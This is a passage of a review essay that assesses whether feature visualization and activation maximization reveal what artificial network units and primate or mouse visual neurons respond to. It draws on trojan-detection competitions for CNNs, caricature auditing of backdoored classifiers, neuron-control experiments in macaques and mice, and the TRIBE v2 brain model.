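*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. Entrants submitted images or captions for the 12 known triggers, and 100 people again tried to identify the triggers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, an improved version of the adversarial patch generator won and set a new record. Prototype Generation, the only entry based on ordinary feature visualization, came last of four.

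Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, deliberately used very weak priors to avoid details that look sensible but do not come from the network. They found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the triggers behind the class's ordinary features, and changing the objective only partly solved this.

The winning entry added a penalty for patches that resembled the class, and the second-place entry did something similar. Both methods therefore search for things that cause the label but don't belong to the class. This suggests that activation maximization failed partly because it searches for whatever excites the unit most, while someone looking for a flaw needs to find things that excite the unit but shouldn't.

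Prototype Generation did better in a second challenge, in which entrants could use any means to identify four secret objects. It identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. Two other entries, the winning patch generator and TextCAVs, identified all four. TextCAVs made no pictures. It measured how sensitive the network was to a list of named concepts and looked for those that affected the flawed network more than a normal one.

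So experts with time to investigate found triggers using a method whose images helped the public least. The quick tests with volunteers did not provide this kind of evidence, but it comes from only four triggers and one pair of experts, who could also check their ideas in other ways.

Between them, the two rounds produced methods that could reveal every patch and every object. The styles remained elusive.

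### Comparing flawed networks with normal ones

Casper's benchmark depends on people recognizing what is in a picture. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, examined the more basic question of whether the pictures change at all when a network's behaviour does. They compared 24 unusual ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed from one another only in their random starting weights.

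The only optimized images in the study were caricatures. A caricature of a photograph x exaggerates what one layer responds to in it:

x* = arg max f(x′) · f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of the layer's activations for the photograph, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

To score a network, the researchers made a caricature of the same photograph with every network and calculated

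A = (average distance from this network's caricature to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones)

They measured distance with a program that approximates how different two pictures look to people. If the normal caricatures differ from one another by 0.30 on average, and the suspect one differs from them by 0.36, then A is 0.36/0.30, or 1.2. A method "detected" a network if that network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than the average score of each of the 12 normal networks.

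Caricatures detected 17 of the 24 unusual networks, compared with 13 to 15 for four saliency methods. They detected all ten networks that had been trained very differently, for example on noisy or stylized photographs, and all six with backdoors, which are planted triggers like those in the other benchmark. But they detected only one of the four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner. They missed the network trained on blurred faces and all three trained without one of the classes.

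Some of these misses were predictable. A random sample of 50 photographs will usually contain none from a particular class out of 1,000, so there was little chance of detecting that a network had been trained without images of Welsh springer spaniels.

A second test addressed this by measuring the probability that a photograph on which a network behaved abnormally would score higher than a normal one. A useless method would give 50%. For the missing classes, caricatures gave probabilities between 32% and 67%, depending on the layer and the class. For the backdoors, they gave 69–93% in the last layer tested but often close to 50% in earlier layers, while saliency methods gave 94–100%.

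Caricatures had detected the backdoored networks from ordinary photographs that did not contain the trigger. The pictures showed that training had changed something but not what the trigger was, so the test is weaker than Casper's. If two networks treat some inputs differently but their pictures look the same, nobody can predict the difference from the pictures, and even when the pictures differ, people may be unable to interpret them.

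### Images shown to living neurons

The claim that an optimized image excites its target could more easily turn out false for a living neuron than for an artificial unit, because the researcher has to optimize the image on a model of the neuron. An adversarial pattern can excite the model without exciting the neuron.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) ran this test on macaques in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They recorded activity at 107 sites in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual system, and fitted a model based on an artificial vision network. Images optimized to excite one site typically raised its firing rate about 39% above the highest rate natural images had produced. They could also raise one site's activity while holding down others that responded to the same part of the picture, though they describe the method as "not yet perfect".

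Their model accounted for about 89% of the variation that ordinary images caused in the neurons' responses, but only 54% for its own optimized images. The optimized images did excite the neurons, as the model predicted, but it predicted the strength of their responses less accurately.

In the same year, Edgar Walker and colleagues tested mice in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They trained a network to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and then showed the mice images optimized to excite the network's versions of those neurons. Neuroscientists usually describe V1 neurons as detectors of edges or stripes at a particular angle. Many of the optimized images contained more complicated patterns, and recordings confirmed that these excited the real neurons more than the simpler patterns that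 the standard account would suggest.

In *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network* (2019), Carlos Ponce and colleagues optimized pictures using recordings from real neurons instead of a model of them. They used an image generator of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues had applied to artificial networks. A program showed a monkey a batch of generated pictures, recorded how strongly a neuron fired at each, and made the next batch from the generator's input codes for the pictures that drew the strongest responses. In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the neuron's response to the generated pictures rose significantly over successive batches. Some of the pictures came to resemble faces or animals, and others looked like nothing familiar.

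All three studies strongly support the excitation claim and show that activation maximization can work on a system whose inner workings the researchers do not know. Whether they support the other claims also depends on what else would have excited the same neurons.

### One neuron, two very different pictures

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) repeated the breeding experiment with two generators. The older one tends to produce textures without whole objects, while BigGAN produces realistic objects. Each neuron guided a separate search with each generator, so any difference between the final pictures had to come from the generators or from chance.

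The table shows how often each search significantly raised the neuron's firing. The areas run from early to late in the visual system, ending with the posterior part of the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, images from the two generators also eventually produced about the same level of firing. At one site, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have called the neuron a bird detector. Wang says in a Harvard Gazette article, *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* (2026), that naming a neuron after a cat or a face can be useful but "can also be a trap".

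Wang and Ponce think the neuron responds to a small local pattern that such pairs of pictures share, such as the curve of the bird's neck. Alternatively, the neuron may respond to two unrelated things, as in superposition. Their measurements slightly favour the shared pattern. Two pictures evolved for the same neuron had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pictures evolved for different neurons, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing which parts of each picture affected the neuron's response gave a clearer result, with a median correlation of 0.13 for the same neuron and almost zero for different ones.

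The timing of the responses also differed, even though the average firing rates were equal. In posterior IT, the texture pictures produced more activity between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the object pictures produced more from about 110 milliseconds onwards. The search used only the average, so it scored the two equally.

### Driving a neuron without describing it

The bird and the brown surface both excited the neuron, but at most one of them seems to describe what the neuron does. Interpreting either one required further evidence, which in this case came from comparing the two.

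A picture can also control neurons without helping a viewer understand them. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), researchers steered groups of IT neurons in macaques with subtle changes to ordinary scenes. A person looking at one of these scenes would learn very little about the neurons. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues developed a way to make adversarial attacks directly on a primate's brain activity, and used it to question the belief that copying the brain would make artificial networks robust.

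The mechanism claim needs another kind of evidence, since none of these experiments followed the signal from one neuron to the next. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) shrank models of V4 neurons until they were small enough to study in detail, then worked out how one model neuron detects dots. The result is a testable hypothesis about the circuit in the brain. An optimized image of dots would have suggested what to investigate but could not have supplied that hypothesis.

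### Models that predict alike and control differently

Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard (2025) used neural recordings for a harder test, which covers a range of responses instead of only the maximum. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, they recorded from areas of IT that respond to faces in two macaques. They fitted two models of each neural site, one based on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other on an adversarially trained one. The two models predicted responses to photographs not used in the fitting about equally well.

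The researchers then used feature accentuation, the method that exaggerates what excites a unit in an existing photograph. They made 11 versions of each of ten photographs, for which the model predicted steadily increasing responses, from well below the response to the original to well above it. They showed these versions to the monkeys the next day and calculated how closely the neurons' firing followed the predictions.

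| Model that made the images | Correlation, first monkey | Correlation, second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Each figure is an average over only five sites, which the researchers chose because their responses were the most reliable. But the gap is large and appeared in both animals. To the researchers, the robust model's images seemed to emphasize the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's images seemed to emphasize textures such as hair and fur.

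They also made images for which the two models gave conflicting scores. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (Wang, 2025) reports that images scoring high on the ordinary model and low on the robust one reduced the neurons' firing, while images with the opposite scores increased it.

The project later grew to five macaques and ten artificial networks (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but the images generated from them differed greatly. The adversarially trained networks again controlled the neurons best. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) presents the same approach as a way to distinguish models that ordinary prediction scores cannot separate. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding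 axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about robust networks.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict well and control badly. Suppose a picture has two properties, the strength x₁ of a broad pattern and the strength x₂ of a fine one, and a neuron responds only to the first:

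neuron: r = x₁

good model: r = x₁

flawed model: r = x₁ + 3x₂

In photographs, fine patterns are weak and vary little. If x₁ typically varies by 1 and x₂ by 0.01, the flawed model's extra term changes its predictions by only about 0.03, which is too little for any realistic set of recordings to reveal the error.

Now suppose we use each model to change a picture by a total distance of 1, in the direction that raises its predicted response the most. The good model adds 1 to x₁, and the neuron's response rises by 1. The flawed model adds 0.32 to x₁ and 0.95 to x₂. It predicts a rise of 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.32, because most of the change went into a pattern that doesn't affect the neuron.

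The flawed model would still correctly predict a rise of 1 for the good model's picture. Similarly, in the Harvard experiments, some models whose own images could not drive neurons could predict which of the other models' images would.

The example is relevant to artificial units too. The flawed model's image describes the neuron poorly but the model accurately, since the model does respond strongly to the fine pattern. The optimized images revealed this difference between the models, which tests on photographs had missed. That is good evidence that such images can show what a model is sensitive to, including things that rarely matter for photographs. It also means that an accurate image of a model can lead people to expect the wrong responses from whatever the model represents.

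These experiments come closer to testing the prediction claim than the 2019 ones did, because the images had to produce 11 different levels of response. However, the predictions came from the models, and nobody asked a person to look at the accentuated photographs and predict how the neuron would respond to a new photograph.

### The face area of a brain model

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* uses a different kind of known answer. Neuroscientists have a good idea of which inputs many brain regions prefer. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts scanner measurements of activity across the human brain from the video a person is watching, and its developers did not build these preferences into it. If optimized images show what the model has learned, the image for its face area should look like a face.

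The researchers made five images for each of seven regions, starting from different random noise. They maximized

(average activation in the region) − (average activation in the rest of the brain)

apart from a small penalty on strong waves. Without the second term, the images tended to excite many regions at once.

The results broadly matched what neuroscientists would expect. Images for the early visual areas contained small edges, and the patterns became larger towards V4. All five images for the face area contained parts of faces. The still images for an area that responds to motion contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph.

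The images for an area that responds most to places were less clear. They showed mostly straight, parallel lines, which the researchers declined to call scenes or buildings. Someone who did not already know what the area responds to would probably not have guessed it from these images. The image made for V3 excited the model's V4 (0.25) more than V3 itself (0.18).

Colour images made for the face area reached a slightly higher activation than grey ones (0.343 against 0.339), but the grey images showed a clearer face because the colour ones had a fine adversarial pattern over it. A higher activation therefore did not guarantee a better picture of what the area prefers, even though the area was already known to prefer faces.

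The researchers recommend looking at several images and choosing a representative one, instead of taking the one with the highest activation. In their own figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had obtained. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it weakens the test, because they already knew that the area responds to faces and their choice made the result agree better with that answer. If nobody knew what a region did, a researcher who chose images this way would favour whatever they expected to find.

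The experiment is also evidence only about the model. The face area's strong response to the optimized image is a prediction, and the researchers did not scan anyone to test it. The Harvard experiments are a reason for caution, because they showed that a model can predict responses to ordinary images well and still be badly wrong about its own optimized images.

Researchers have done the missing step with another method, BrainDiVE, which uses a diffusion model to generate images for chosen brain regions. An abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* reports that when 12 new people viewed these images in a scanner, the images activated the intended regions more selectively than natural images did. However, the diffusion model's prior could have supplied some of the detail in a generated face. The TRIBE v2 researchers had tried to avoid this problem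 by not using such a prior.
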